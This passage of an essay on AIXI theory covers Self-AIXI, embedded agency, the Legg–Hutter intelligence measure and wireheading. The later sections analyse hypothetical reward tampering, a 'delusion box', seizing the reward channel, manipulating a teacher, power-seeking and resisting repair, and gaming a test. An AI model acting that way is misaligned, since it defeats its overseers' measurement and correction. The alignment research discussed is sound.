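where Q(h, a) is the return it expects if it takes action a now and afterwards acts as it predicts it will. Only one maximisation is left. Each choice is at least as good, by the agent's own estimate, as what it would have done by default. The choice then becomes part of the history, so the self-model can learn to predict improvements of this kind, and later estimates take them into account.

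Catt and colleagues compared runnable approximations of Self-AIXI and AIXI in five environments. The Self-AIXI approximation did better in three and equally well in the other two. They also prove that Self-AIXI's expected performance converges to AIXI's, but the proof needs an assumption about what happens when the agent departs from its usual behaviour, which they conjecture holds outside exotic cases. Kim and Lee, following a criticism by Cole Wyeth, call the assumptions behind the proof unjustified.

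Self-AIXI could fail to explore in the version of the buttons example where left always gives a reward of 0.3. Suppose B again has a probability of 0.2, and Self-AIXI predicts that it will press left in future whatever happens. Trying right would then give an expected reward of 0.2 now instead of 0.3 and change nothing later, because the agent doesn't expect to act on what it learns. It therefore presses left, which confirms its prediction, and never learns what reward right gives. AIXI would have tried right if it had at least two steps remaining.

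Kim and Lee solve this by making Self-AIXI choose a random action a small fraction of the time, so it eventually presses right. If right gives a reward of 1, the agent knows that B is true and prefers right from then on, whatever it had predicted about itself. They prove that with this change the agent's performance eventually comes close to the best possible, with a gap that depends on how often it acts at random.

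Their own agent, AIQI, also has no model of the environment. It predicts its return directly from the history and a proposed action, then takes the action with the highest predicted return, though it too sometimes chooses at random. Because the return on an action isn't known until many steps later, AIQI inserts past returns into its record only at long, regular intervals and uses a separate predictor for each position in the cycle.

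Kim and Lee's theorem specifies how to choose these settings for any desired accuracy. If the discount factor is 0.99 and the agent should end up within 0.1 of the best achievable value, it is enough to add up rewards over 917 steps, sort the returns into 10,000 levels, act at random once in 10,000 steps and insert a return every 1,307 steps. AIQI thus meets a version of the standard that AIXI fails to meet, but to do so it must keep exploring forever.

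AIXI keeps one advantage over AIQI. If some policy can learn to act optimally throughout a class of environments from a record of another agent's behaviour, AIXI can too. AIQI sometimes can't, because it learns how well actions turned out for the agent that took them, and that agent may have acted badly afterwards.

Genewein and colleagues see these results as some support for how companies now build AI systems, by training a very large predictor and then adding planning and decision-making. If prediction accounts for most of AIXI's ability, better predictors might bring AI much closer to universal intelligence. The researchers call this argument neither complete nor conclusive. Its weak point is that the theorems describe the limiting behaviour of a predictor whose hypotheses include the truth, so they don't establish how close a network trained on a finite amount of text comes to that ideal.

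### An agent outside its own hypotheses

Every world in AIXI's sum is computable, but AIXI itself isn't, so no world in the sum contains AIXI. The equation treats the agent as separate from the world and connected to it only through actions and percepts. A physical machine would be part of the world, running on hardware that other things could damage or alter. Researchers call this the problem of embedded agency.

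AIXI is not computable, but it gives weight only to computable environments. When two AIXI agents interact, each is part of the other's environment, so each faces an environment to which it gives no weight. The theorem that AIXI's predictions become accurate requires a "grain of truth", meaning that the true environment must have some weight, however small. Without it, the two agents may never learn to predict each other.

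Meulemans and colleagues explain that adding the missing agent to the list of hypotheses doesn't help. Suppose Ann's hypotheses about Ben don't include his actual policy. If she adds it, her beliefs change, and so does her best policy. That new policy may be missing from Ben's hypotheses, and if he adds it, his best policy changes too. The theory needs a set of hypotheses that already contains the agents who reason with it.

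One solution uses a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves query the device. A typical question is whether a program will output 1 with a probability above one half. A program could be written to query the oracle about itself and do the opposite of the answer. The oracle avoids the contradiction by randomly answering yes or no with equal probability. The program then outputs 1 with a probability of exactly one half, so neither answer is wrong. In 2016, Leike and colleagues used such oracles to define a set of environments, some of which contain other agents of the same kind.

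Self-AIXI and AIQI have their own grain-of-truth problem, because their hypotheses must allow for their own behaviour. Catt and colleagues assumed that Self-AIXI's policy was among its hypotheses without showing how to ensure this. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) applies reflective oracles to Self-AIXI, and Kim and Lee use them for AIQI.

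All these agents keep their own policy separate from the environment. In November 2025, Meulemans and colleagues removed this separation. Each of their agent's hypotheses is a whole universe that generates the agent's actions as well as its percepts. The agent therefore learns about the world from its own behaviour. If it finds itself cooperating, it has evidence that similar agents will cooperate too.

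A prisoner's dilemma with invented rewards shows the effect. Two agents choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the other gets 0. An ordinary AIXI-style agent assigns some fixed probability to the other player cooperating, and defecting has a higher expected reward whatever that probability is.

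Now suppose the embedded agent gives a weight of 0.8 to universes where the other player runs the same program and makes the same choice, and 0.2 to universes where the other player tosses a coin. If the agent cooperates, the other player cooperates with probability 0.9, for an expected reward of 0.54. If it defects, that probability is 0.1, and the expected reward is 0.28. So the agent cooperates, as it would for any weight above 3/7 on the identical player.

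The universal prior supports this way of thinking, because a universe with two copies of one program takes fewer bits to describe than one with two unrelated programs, and so starts with more weight. Meulemans and colleagues prove that under such a prior the agent's policy always carries some information about its environment. They also prove that embedded agents with a grain of truth approach a state in which each does nearly as well as it can by its own beliefs. In that state, agents can cooperate in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, which ordinary game theory rules out.

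The result depends on a disputed decision rule. Evidential decision theory ranks an action by how good it would be to learn that one had taken it. Causal decision theory counts only what the action causes, so it recommends defecting, since cooperating doesn't cause the other player to cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues chose the evidential rule because it makes cooperation possible and because today's AI models also estimate conditional probabilities, but neither reason would persuade a causal decision theorist.

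Predicting actions and percepts together isn't enough to solve the problem. Meulemans and colleagues describe an agent called Joint AIXI, which Wyeth and Hutter studied at about the same time. It uses a standard universal predictor for both actions and percepts, but its own behaviour isn't computable in the required sense, so its hypotheses still exclude the agent itself, and it fails to learn some sequences. To include the agent, Meulemans and colleagues use either a reflective oracle or a new predictor that the programs among its own hypotheses can consult. They prove that such a predictor exists, but this is still far from being able to run one.

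### The missing goal

The formalism doesn't give AIXI a goal, since r in the equation is just a number that arrives with each percept. In his 2003 paper, Hutter explains that humans will eventually be the agent's environment, and that "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong".

The same paper observes that designers usually know neither the environment nor the utility function in advance, and presents AIXI as a solution to both problems. The sum over programs does solve the first problem in principle, but it only partly solves the second. Rewards are among the percepts, so every program in the sum is also a hypothesis about what earns reward. AIXI can therefore work out what its teachers are rewarding, but the teachers still have to decide what to reward.

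Hutter's example of a sparse reward is +1 for winning a game of chess, −1 for losing and 0 otherwise. Swapping the two signs would produce an agent that is extremely good at losing, just as swapping the utilities reversed the police robot's decision. For a humanoid robot with an AIXI brain, Hutter suggests combining the robot's own "well-being", such as its battery level, with rewards and punishments from a teacher. The designer decides how much each should count.

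The equation also counts reward regardless of why it arrives. Hutter writes that such a robot might manipulate or threaten its teacher to get more reward. This is close to wireheading, and it is one reason some researchers would have the agent maximise something other than reward.

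## Measuring intelligence with the same mathematics

AIXI searches for the policy with the highest average reward over all computable worlds. For any single policy, the same average is a score of how well that policy does. Legg and Hutter (2007) propose this score in *Universal Intelligence* as a definition of intelligence for machines, and it applies equally to animals and people.

### From a sentence to a formula

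Legg and Hutter first condense existing definitions into one sentence. They write that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then replace each part of the sentence with mathematics.

The first part is the goal, which the agent has to know. A goal built into the agent would limit it to that one goal, and explaining the goal in words would exclude dogs and most machines. Legg and Hutter therefore use a reward, much as an animal trainer uses food. The environment produces the reward, so it also defines the goal. For example, an environment that rewards checkmate makes winning at chess the goal. This only works if the agent can't set its own reward, because a perfect agent that could do so would give itself the maximum forever.

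The definition must also measure an agent's ability to achieve the goal. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per step. A second agent explores for 80 steps, earning 0.2 per step, and then earns 1 per step. After 100 steps the first agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 steps the second leads by 936 to 900. Which agent is better depends on how much later rewards count. To avoid having to choose a discount factor, Legg and Hutter allow only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. An agent's ability in an environment is then its expected total reward there, V(π in ν).

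They take the "wide range of environments" to be every computable environment. A narrower range would not capture the difference between Garry Kasparov and Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat him at chess. If somebody changed the rules, Kasparov would still be a strong player, but Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers reprogrammed it.

There are infinitely many computable environments, so they can't all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, and point out that the expected answers on ordinary intelligence tests already depend on a preference for simple explanations. For example, the expected continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, which follows from the simple rule 2k. The more complicated formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but its fifth is 58.

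Using the weights of the universal prior, the score is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) · V(π in ν), summed over all computable environments ν

Υ is the Greek letter upsilon, and Legg and Hutter write μ where this formula has ν. K(ν) measures how complex the environment is, not how hard it is to do well there. An environment can have a large K and still be very easy if it gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does.

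Averaging also separates intelligence from luck. In another of their examples, a man lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" He hands over the note only if the answer is yes. After a few rounds, any intelligent player says yes every time. Unknown to the player, the man will shoot anyone who says yes in round 13. Someone not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say no in that round and survive. That person does better in this one environment, but the simpler environments, where saying yes continues to earn money, have more weight in the average.

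### Specialists and generalists

Suppose there were only two environments, with complexities of 3 and 5 bits. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, or 0.125 and about 0.031.

| Agent | Value where K = 3 | Value where K = 5 | Υ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Specialist in the complex environment | 0 | 1 | 0.031 |
| Generalist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.078 |
| Specialist in the simple environment | 1 | 0 | 0.125 |

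The generalist scores two and a half times as much as the agent that specializes in the complex environment, although both have the same total before weighting. The agent that specializes in the simple environment scores higher than both. Generality raises the score only when the environments it covers have enough combined weight. With the full set of environments they usually do, because no single environment has much of the total weight.

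Legg and Hutter apply the same reasoning to Deep Blue. It plays chess extremely well but does badly everywhere else, and chess has a small weight because it takes many bits to describe. They compare it with a very basic learner that keeps a table of which action has brought the best reward after each observation, takes that action 90% of the time and otherwise acts at random. This learner could never play good chess, but its Υ is higher than Deep Blue's because it can exploit some regularity in many environments.

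Small improvements to the basic learner, such as looking two steps ahead, raise its score further. Legg and Hutter describe a playground slide where resting at the bottom gives a small reward at every step, while climbing gives no reward but allows the agent to slide down for a much larger one. Climbing and then sliding earns more than five times as much reward as resting twice. An agent that considers only the next reward stays at the bottom, except when it climbs by chance.

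AIXI has the highest Υ score by construction, because Υ is a policy's expected reward under the universal prior and AIXI is defined as the policy that maximises this quantity. Legg and Hutter derived the measure from an earlier ranking of agents that Hutter had built to reflect AIXI's equations. AIXI's top score is therefore not independent evidence that AIXI is intelligent. That conclusion requires a separate argument that Υ captures what people mean by "intelligence".

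One reason to doubt the measure is that complicated environments barely affect an agent's score. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet the score depends almost entirely on the simpler ones. Legg and Hutter themselves wonder whether people would score much higher than some learning algorithms, since much of the human brain is specialised for processing input from the human senses.

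### Ability and goals

An objective fixes one goal, whereas Υ averages over all the goals that computable environments can reward. For almost any goal, the average also includes its opposite at nearly the same weight. For example, a program that rewards losing at chess is only a few bits longer than one that rewards winning. An agent with a high Υ would do well in either environment, so its score can't be used to predict which goal it will pursue.

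In 2012, the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the general idea the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. A contributor to the online discussion *measuring intelligence and reverse engineering goals* similarly holds that intelligence is the ability to find ways of achieving goals, wherever those goals come from. AIXI illustrates the thesis because its designers can replace the rewards without changing the rest of the equation.

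Moral realists, who believe that there are objective moral truths, often object that a superintelligence would discover those truths and act on them. They think it would be strange for a machine to understand everything except why it shouldn't do something monstrous. Defenders of the thesis reply that the machine could understand why and still do it. In the formula, a discovery about the world changes the probabilities but not U. A machine that learned that an act was wrong would better predict how people would react to it, but would avoid it only if U gave some weight to avoiding wrong acts.

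This reply works for any agent that, like the formula, keeps its beliefs separate from its goals. Whether a trained neural network does so is an empirical question. But the thesis is about which agents are possible, so one design that separates the two is enough to support it. We can't infer from the thesis which goals the machines that companies build are likely to have.

Υ doesn't completely separate ability from goals. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) describe AIXI's "twin sister", which minimises expected reward. Minimising takes exactly as much skill as maximising, since replacing every reward r with 1 − r turns a minimiser into a maximiser, yet the twin's Υ is the lowest possible. A highly capable machine that ignored its rewards and pursued some other goal would also score badly in most environments. A high score therefore shows that an agent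 pursued reward during the test, but not whether it wanted the reward for its own sake or as a means to something else.

### Making the score the objective

There are two ways to tell a machine to be as intelligent as possible, and both still require the designer to choose a goal.

The designer could search for the policy with the highest Υ. The result would be AIXI, or the best approximation the available hardware allows, but somebody would still have to decide what to reward.

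Alternatively, the designer could make Υ the machine's own utility function, so that U is the score of whatever system the machine turns itself into. This specifies a goal, but a bad one. Genewein and colleagues note that some algorithms approximate AIXI from below and improve with more computing power, though the simplest need very rapidly growing resources to keep improving steadily. A machine with this goal would therefore always have a use for more hardware. Its objective would include people's welfare only as one of the countless things that some environment rewards.

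Such a machine also couldn't calculate its own score, because K is incomputable, so it would have to maximise an estimate. Legg and Hutter warn that a test which runs through environments in order of program length, shortest first, must reset the agent between trials, or the agent could cheat by learning the order. A machine whose only goal was a high estimate would have a strong incentive to look for such shortcuts.

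### A test that runs on a computer

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, but sampling can give an estimate. Legg and Veness (2011) built a test that does this in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* and called the result the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ).

Their method avoids calculating K. They generate a program by choosing its bits at random until the program is complete, let the agent interact with it, and record the total reward. They repeat this thousands of times and take the plain average. Each extra bit halves the chance of drawing a particular program, so short programs get their greater weight automatically.

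Legg and Veness wrote the programs in BF, a language with eight symbols, and added an instruction for random numbers. A string of BF symbols is very likely to be a usable program, but some programs never halt. They therefore discarded any program that took more than 1,000 computing steps to respond to an action. About 90% of programs stayed within this limit. The first bit of each program determined whether to reverse the sign of its rewards, so that an agent acting at random would score 0 on average.

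They tested six agents, listed here from the lowest score to the highest in trials of 100,000 steps.

| Agent | How it chooses |
| --- | --- |
| Random | At random |
| Freq | Usually repeats the action with the best average reward, ignoring observations |
| Q(0) | Learns the long-run value of each action after each observation |
| Q(λ) | Also gives earlier actions credit for a later reward |
| HLQ(λ) | Works like Q(λ) but adjusts its own learning rate |
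| MC-AIXI | Predicts what will happen and plans ahead |

Legg and Veness expected this order. In shorter trials every learning agent scored lower, and MC-AIXI no longer ranked first because its more complex model of the world takes longer to learn. Giving MC-AIXI more time to plan consistently raised its score. Letting its predictions draw on more of the past seemed to stop helping beyond a depth of eight, although the measurements were too noisy to be sure.

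The test shows that the definition gives sensible results for simple agents, but those agents span only a small part of the range from chance to AIXI. Legg and Veness also mention a related test, by Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues, in which people did no better than basic Q-learning. They suspect that its environments contained simple random patterns, which suit algorithms better than people. If so, the choice of environments can greatly affect a test's results, even when the results for machines are sensible.

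### Which universal machine?

Switching to another universal Turing machine changes K by only a limited amount, but each extra bit of K halves an environment's weight, so even a small change can reverse a ranking of agents. Suppose a different machine changes the complexities of the two environments in the earlier example from 3 and 5 to 5 and 3. The agent that does well only in the second environment now scores 0.125, above the generalist's unchanged 0.078.

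Hibbard (2008) raised this problem soon after Legg and Hutter's paper. He showed that the measure is biased unless the choice of machine is constrained, and he proved a "no free lunch" result for a finite version of it. Such results show that when all problems count equally, no agent does better on average than any other. Any differences in agents' Υ scores must therefore come partly from the weights.

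Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 how bad the problem can get. They start with an ordinary universal prior and any computable policy, such as doing nothing. They then add an environment that behaves as the ordinary prior predicts while the agent follows that policy, but gives a reward of 0 forever if the agent ever departs from it. They call this outcome "hell", and they call a prior that gives the added environment most of the weight a "dogmatic prior".

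An AIXI with a dogmatic prior can't learn that hell doesn't exist unless it disobeys the policy. As long as it obeys, the hell environment and the ordinary prior make identical predictions, so no observation can shift weight from one to the other. If hell has about 99% of the weight, disobeying is worth at most about 0.01, even if it would otherwise lead to a perfect reward forever. The agent therefore obeys whenever obeying is worth more than that.

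Some versions of AIXI therefore have close to the lowest possible intelligence when it is measured with a different universal Turing machine. Leike and Hutter describe an agent that earns a reward for each bit it predicts correctly. If the dogma is a policy that gets only every third bit right, AIXI keeps following it and does worse than random guessing.

One can also rig the measure without changing AIXI. If nearly all the weight goes to an environment where AIXI's first action leads to hell and every other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever, AIXI's Υ is close to 0, while any agent that starts differently scores nearly 1. Similarly, any computable policy, even doing nothing, can score very close to the maximum for some choice of machine. Leike and Hutter conclude that Legg–Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective" and that AIXI is a relative theory.

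Defenders of the measure usually reply that nobody would choose such a machine. Legg and Hutter had already suggested using only simple machines, and expected the choice among them to matter little for highly intelligent agents. Legg and Veness offer some evidence for this. BF was the first machine they tried, and changes such as a different number of symbols on its tape left the results much the same. They also argue that a very powerful agent like AIXI would do well on any machine if it could practise on sample environments before the test.

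Leike and Hutter agree that their machines are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. One proposal is to require that the chosen machine and some standard machine can each simulate the other with a short program. Leike and Hutter object that somebody then has to choose the standard machine. The requirement might also still allow some dogmatic machines. By Leike and Hutter's figures for the dogmatic prior above, simulating the ordinary machine on the bad one takes only about 7 extra bits. The length of the program for the reverse simulation depends mainly on how complicated the dogma is, and "do nothing" is a simple dogma.

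Another possibility is to give up neutrality. Legg and Veness suggest that a more complex machine could have three-dimensional space and elementary physics built in, so that each problem's weight would roughly match how often it occurs in real life. Genewein and colleagues similarly suggest collecting as much data as possible from the situations that matter and training a predictor on it, which in effect lets the data determine the weights. Either approach would make the score more useful to people, but the score would no longer be the universal measure that Legg and Hutter set out to define.

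### Other agents in the environment

Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, use the measure to argue that intelligence lies on a continuum, with human-level AI some way along it, superintelligence much further along and AIXI at the end. Their working definition of superintelligence instead refers to groups of human experts, and an agent doesn't need a numerical Υ to meet it. They also point out that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so a fair comparison is between AIXI and a neural network together with its training method, or between a trained network and an AIXI that has seen the same training data.

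*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) criticizes this way of thinking for favoring solitary agents. It cites Legg and Hutter's paper as an example of an approach that tacitly assumes that the environment doesn't depend on the agent's policy, that it stays the same between training and use, and that other agents are merely things to predict. The opening example is a Friday evening in San Francisco when three competing AI booking systems make phantom restaurant reservations to secure tables for their users. The restaurants' own AI systems respond by overbooking. Each system does its job flawlessly, but the fully booked restaurants have empty tables and hundreds of people can't get a meal.

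Genewein and colleagues reply that "all computable tasks" includes environments that change and react, and every computable task that requires cooperation. So in principle, a high Υ requires the ability to cooperate. They add that avoiding a solipsistic superintelligence is an important problem in practice, and that today's mostly static tests are unlikely to solve it.

The reply succeeds against the second assumption and partly against the first. An environment in Υ's sum can respond to everything the agent has done so far, so the sum can include a program for a restaurant that starts overbooking after too many phantom reservations. But Υ scores each agent separately, by its own reward. Trivedi and colleagues use "cooperation" for the process by which a whole society reaches good arrangements and avoids bad ones. Each of the three booking systems could have a very high Υ and the evening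 could still go wrong, because no term in the formula represents the result for everyone. The sum also leaves out other AIXI agents, which aren't computable, so the score doesn't measure how well AIXI would interact with them.

### Skill and the cost of acquiring it

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet made a more basic objection, that skill is not intelligence. A designer can give a system almost any level of skill at a task by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough training data. If two students get the same mark in an exam, but one studied for a hundred hours and the other for one, most people would guess that the second is more intelligent. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much experience it has had.

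A result by Leike and Hutter shows how far Υ is from this. With discounted rewards, an agent that learns nothing can get arbitrarily close to AIXI's score by looking up AIXI's actions in a stored table for enough steps and then doing anything at all. Legg and Hutter had considered a similar case and wrote that if a machine succeeds across a huge range of environments, it doesn't matter whether it uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table.

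An agent that learns efficiently scores somewhat higher on Υ, because it needs less experience in an environment before it starts collecting reward. But Υ makes no deduction for knowledge the agent had at the start, which is Chollet's complaint. Which definition is better depends on the purpose. For predicting what a machine could do to the world, its skill matters more than how it acquired that skill. Chollet's definition is probably the better guide to how the machine would cope with something its designers never anticipated.

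### Measures for a single goal

Some measures fix one utility function, or one ranking of outcomes, and ask how effectively an agent pursues it. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed the best-known of them in *Measuring Optimization Power*. Count the possible outcomes that are at least as good, by the agent's own preferences, as the one it achieved, and divide by the number of all possible outcomes. The fewer bits of luck a random choice would need to do as well, the weaker the optimiser:

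optimisation power = log₂(all outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good)

A result in the top 1 in 1,024 scores 10 bits, and a result in the top 1 in a million scores about 20.

Counting outcomes treats them all as equally likely, which can give an agent credit for something that would have happened anyway. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a review of several such measures, compares the result with a default, such as what would probably happen if the agent did nothing. Suppose a machine treats a patient, who recovers fully, the best possible outcome. This counts as 0.15 bits if 90% of untreated patients recover fully, and 10 bits if 1 in 1,024 do.

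The number of bits depends only on how outcomes rank, so moving from the best 1 in 1,024 to the best 1 in 2,048 always adds one bit, whether the improvement saves a life or a penny. A single result can also be luck, as when someone wins a lottery at odds of 1 in 14 million and achieves almost 24 bits without any skill. And an observer has to know the agent's preferences before counting the bits.

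Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, has proposed a definition that doesn't take the goal as given. A policy has goal-directed intelligence of at least g bits if there is some utility function U, and some prior, for which every policy that does at least as well satisfies

C(policy) ≥ C(U) + D + g

C is complexity in bits, and D measures how far the prior departs from a standard one. So matching the agent takes at least g more bits than describing its goal and starting beliefs.

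Suppose a program must be at least 10,000 bits long to cure as many patients as a medical machine does. If the goal of curing patients takes 400 bits to describe and D is 100, the machine has a goal-directed intelligence of at least 9,500 bits.

The term C(U) prevents a trick from the discussion of utility functions, where a machine that follows an arbitrary table of actions counts as maximising a reward of +1 for each action in the table. Describing that reward takes about as many bits as describing the table, leaving almost nothing for g. A rock also has a low g because, although it perfectly maximises the utility function "stay still", a very short program does too. Kosoy notes that once U and the prior are fixed, her measure is essentially Yudkowsky's, applied to policies instead of outcomes, with simpler policies counting for more.

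Unlike Υ, this definition links an agent's intelligence to a particular goal, one that makes g large. A version of AIXI that minimises reward would count as just as intelligent as AIXI. But establishing a value of g for a real system requires showing that no simpler policy does as well, and nobody knows how to do that for anything as complicated as a modern AI model.

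## What the utility function scores: rewards, observations or the world

The designers must decide what U takes as its input. In the medical example, U could score the patient's ratings, the nurse's notes or the infection itself. All three usually improve or worsen together, so a machine that can only order drugs will behave in much the same way whichever one U scores. A machine that can also change the ratings or the notes directly may behave differently depending on which one U scores.

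### Rewards

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, separate the reward that an evaluator issues from the reward that the agent receives. In their example, a chess judge looks at the board and issues 1 if the agent has won, −1 if it has lost and 0 otherwise. The agent receives

r = d(judge's reward)

where d stands for whatever the agent's sensors do to the signal. Normally d leaves the signal alone. But the agent's actions can affect its sensors as well as the board, and if it makes them report 1 all the time, it receives 1 even when the judge issues −1.

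An agent that maximises reward picks the action a with the highest value of

V(a) = Σ P(s | a) · P(r | s) · r, summed over states s and rewards r

A state s includes the position on the board and the condition of the sensors. The judge's reward doesn't appear in the formula. If the agent knows how to alter its sensors, altering them is worth 1, which is more than playing an opponent who might win is worth.

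Wireheading is raising the measured reward or observed success by interfering with the measurement. Hibbard explains in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) that the name comes from rats that neglected to eat because they could activate a wire connected to the pleasure centres of their brains.

Everitt and Hutter also ran a small simulation. The agent could move to any of 20 states, which combined five situations with four conditions of the reward sensor: working, reversing the reward's sign, stuck at −3 and stuck at 3. The reward-maximising agent always chose a state with the sensor stuck at 3. This confirms what the formula implies, but it is weak evidence about a machine that is uncertain whether it can tamper at all, because the simulated agent could tamper without penalty and predict the outcome exactly.

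An argument by Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, covers the uncertain case. They imagine a "delusion box", a device that gives the agent direct control over its own inputs. Let P be the agent's probability that the box exists, and let R be the average reward per step that it can expect without using the box, on a scale where the maximum is 1. According to Hibbard's account of the argument, using the box is worth at least P. Not using it is worth at most R·P + (1 − P), because if there is no box, the agent might earn the full reward of 1 by honest work. Rearranging these gives a threshold. The agent prefers the box whenever

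P > 1 / (2 − R)

The agent needs to be more than 67% sure that the box exists if honest work earns 0.5 per step, and more than 83% sure if it earns 0.8. Exploring can raise P arbitrarily close to 1, so an agent with enough time crosses any threshold below 1.

The argument assumes that the box delivers the maximum reward forever, that honest work doesn't, and that the future is long enough to make the reward lost by exploring negligible. Hibbard points out that Ring and Orseau write their arguments formally but don't give complete proofs. But the arguments don't depend on how the agent computes its probabilities, so they apply to many agents besides AIXI.

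A machine with its reward sensor stuck at the maximum could still do harm, because its future reward depends on the sensor staying stuck and its designers will probably want to repair it. Wyeth and Hutter cite a 2022 paper by Michael Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne for the claim that AIXI would seek power, even at its creators' expense, whatever form of reward they chose. The formula for V(a) suggests why. Anything that might lower later values of r, including a repair, counts against a plan, so an agent that already receives the maximum reward can still improve its prospects by making a repair less likely.

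Whether an agent tries to seize its reward channel depends on its chance of success and on the reward it gets from honest work. Suppose honest work earns 0.99 per step out of a maximum of 1, while an attempt to seize the channel has a 5% chance of failing and leaving the agent with nothing. The attempt is then worth about 0.95 per step, so the agent keeps working. Designers could try to preserve this preference by setting high rewards for honest work, but an agent that earns 0.99 for adequate work has almost nothing to gain from doing better. A more capable agent would also be less likely to fail, which would make the attempt worth more.

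Protecting the sensor wouldn't be enough either. Dewey (2011) argues in *Learning What to Value* that agents built to maximise reward "will often work at cross-purposes to us", because reward isn't what people want from them. In the medical example, the machine could order a drug that makes the patient euphoric. The patient would sincerely rate every week 10, and the rating would reach the machine unaltered. In his 2015 book, Hibbard calls this kind of problem "corrupting the reward generator".

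### Observations and whole histories

A designer could leave out rewards altogether and use whole histories of actions and observations as the outcomes in the general formula:

V(π) = Σ P(h | π) · U(h), summed over histories h

For example, U(h) might be the number of weeks in which the nurse's note reads "recovered". The machine no longer has a reward channel to take over, and nobody has to hand out rewards while it runs. But the notes still reach the machine through its sensors, and it may be able to change them.

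Ring and Orseau's delusion box lets an agent alter observations of every kind. Each action has two parts, an ordinary action and a function d that the agent chooses. The agent receives the result of applying d to the environment's observation. Ring and Orseau considered four agents, only one of which receives rewards.

| Agent | What it scores | Uses the box? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward in the latest percept | Yes |
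| Goal-seeking | Whether its observations meet a fixed condition | Yes |
| Prediction-seeking | Whether it predicts its next observation correctly | Yes |
| Knowledge-seeking | How improbable its history was | Not consistently |

The goal-seeking agent's utility halves with each step of delay, and the box may be the quickest way for it to see what it is looking for. The prediction-seeking agent can use the box to show itself the same thing at every step, which it will then predict perfectly.

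The knowledge-seeking agent has the utility function U(h) = −ρ(h), where ρ(h) is the probability that its prior gives to the history h, so it does best by collecting observations that it considered unlikely. It can predict observations that it has written itself, so it gains little from the box. Hibbard considers this goal too specialised to be a general solution, because designers want agents that can pursue many different aims. A hospital, for example, doesn't want a machine that chooses treatments by how surprising the resulting notes will be.

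Since a history includes the agent's actions, the designer could also give a utility of 0 to every history in which the agent uses the box. This works in Ring and Orseau's setting because using the box is a separate, clearly marked part of the action, but real actions aren't marked this way. Whether unplugging a monitor is tampering or maintenance, for example, depends on whether the monitor works. A machine could also get better notes by ordering a drug that makes patients say they feel well, or by persuading the hospital to hire a less careful nurse. The designer would have to anticipate every such method, and a superintelligent machine would probably find one the designer had missed.

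U(h) also gives the same score to any two worlds that produce exactly the same history, and no list of forbidden actions can change that. A world where the patient recovers scores the same as one where the patient is still ill, if the machine takes the same actions and reads the same notes in both.

### The agent's model of the world

Hibbard bases his solution on the fact that people care about things they can't currently perceive. While writing his paper, he couldn't see or hear his dogs, but he believed they were resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy. He cares about the dogs in his mental model of the house, not what he currently sees or hears of them, so he has no reason to deceive himself about how they are.

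His agent works in two stages. It first finds the program q that best explains its history, giving shorter programs more weight:

q₀ = argmax over q of P(h | q) · 2^(−length of q)

It then scores the hidden states of that program:

U(h) = Σ P(z | h, q₀) · u(h, z), summed over z

Here z is one possible sequence of the model's internal states, and u is the utility of that sequence. Suppose u is 1 if the infection is gone and 0 if it isn't. If the model and the notes so far give a 70% chance that it is gone, then U(h) is 0.7. During an initial training period, the agent pursues a different utility function that makes it learn a model.

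In one of Hibbard's two small examples, the world contains a hidden bit that keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new value at random. The agent observes the bit but can overwrite its observations. It scores 1 whenever its action on the previous step matches the current bit. An agent that watches the bit is right on three steps out of four and half the time on the other, for an average of 0.875. An agent that overwrites its observations has to guess and averages 0.5. The second row of this table shows what would happen if U scored the observation instead of the bit.

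| What the action has to match | Agent watches | Agent overwrites |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The bit in the agent's model | 0.875 | 0.5 |
| The observation | 0.875 | 1 |

With the model-based utility, the agent doesn't tamper with its senses because it needs accurate information to score well. In Hibbard's other example, the agent has to match a bit it never sees, which it must infer from two bits it does see. The world departs from its usual pattern 1% of the time, so an agent that stopped watching would gradually lose track of the hidden bit.

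Hibbard acknowledges that two examples don't prove that a broad class of agents will behave like this. His explanation also depends on the agent needing new information. In a deterministic world, an agent that has learned an accurate model can predict everything without further observation, so it has no reason to keep its senses intact and would be indifferent to a delusion box.

The model also has to be accurate. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself while trying to dry his hair, to show that an agent with a bad model will have serious failures much simpler than wireheading. This is a fair defence of the method, but some of a machine's errors may be less obvious. If the model wrongly treats sedated patients as cured, the machine may score very well for years.

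If the machine keeps revising its model, as Hibbard thinks it often should, and uses the revised model to score outcomes, it could raise its score by steering itself towards evidence that the patient is well. Including actions in the history helps to prevent this. If the history records that the machine forged a note, a good model will attribute the note to the forgery. But this only works for tampering that the model can represent.

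Everitt and Hutter give a more general condition for avoiding wireheading. They divide each state of the world into the condition of the sensors and everything else. If U depends only on everything else, then

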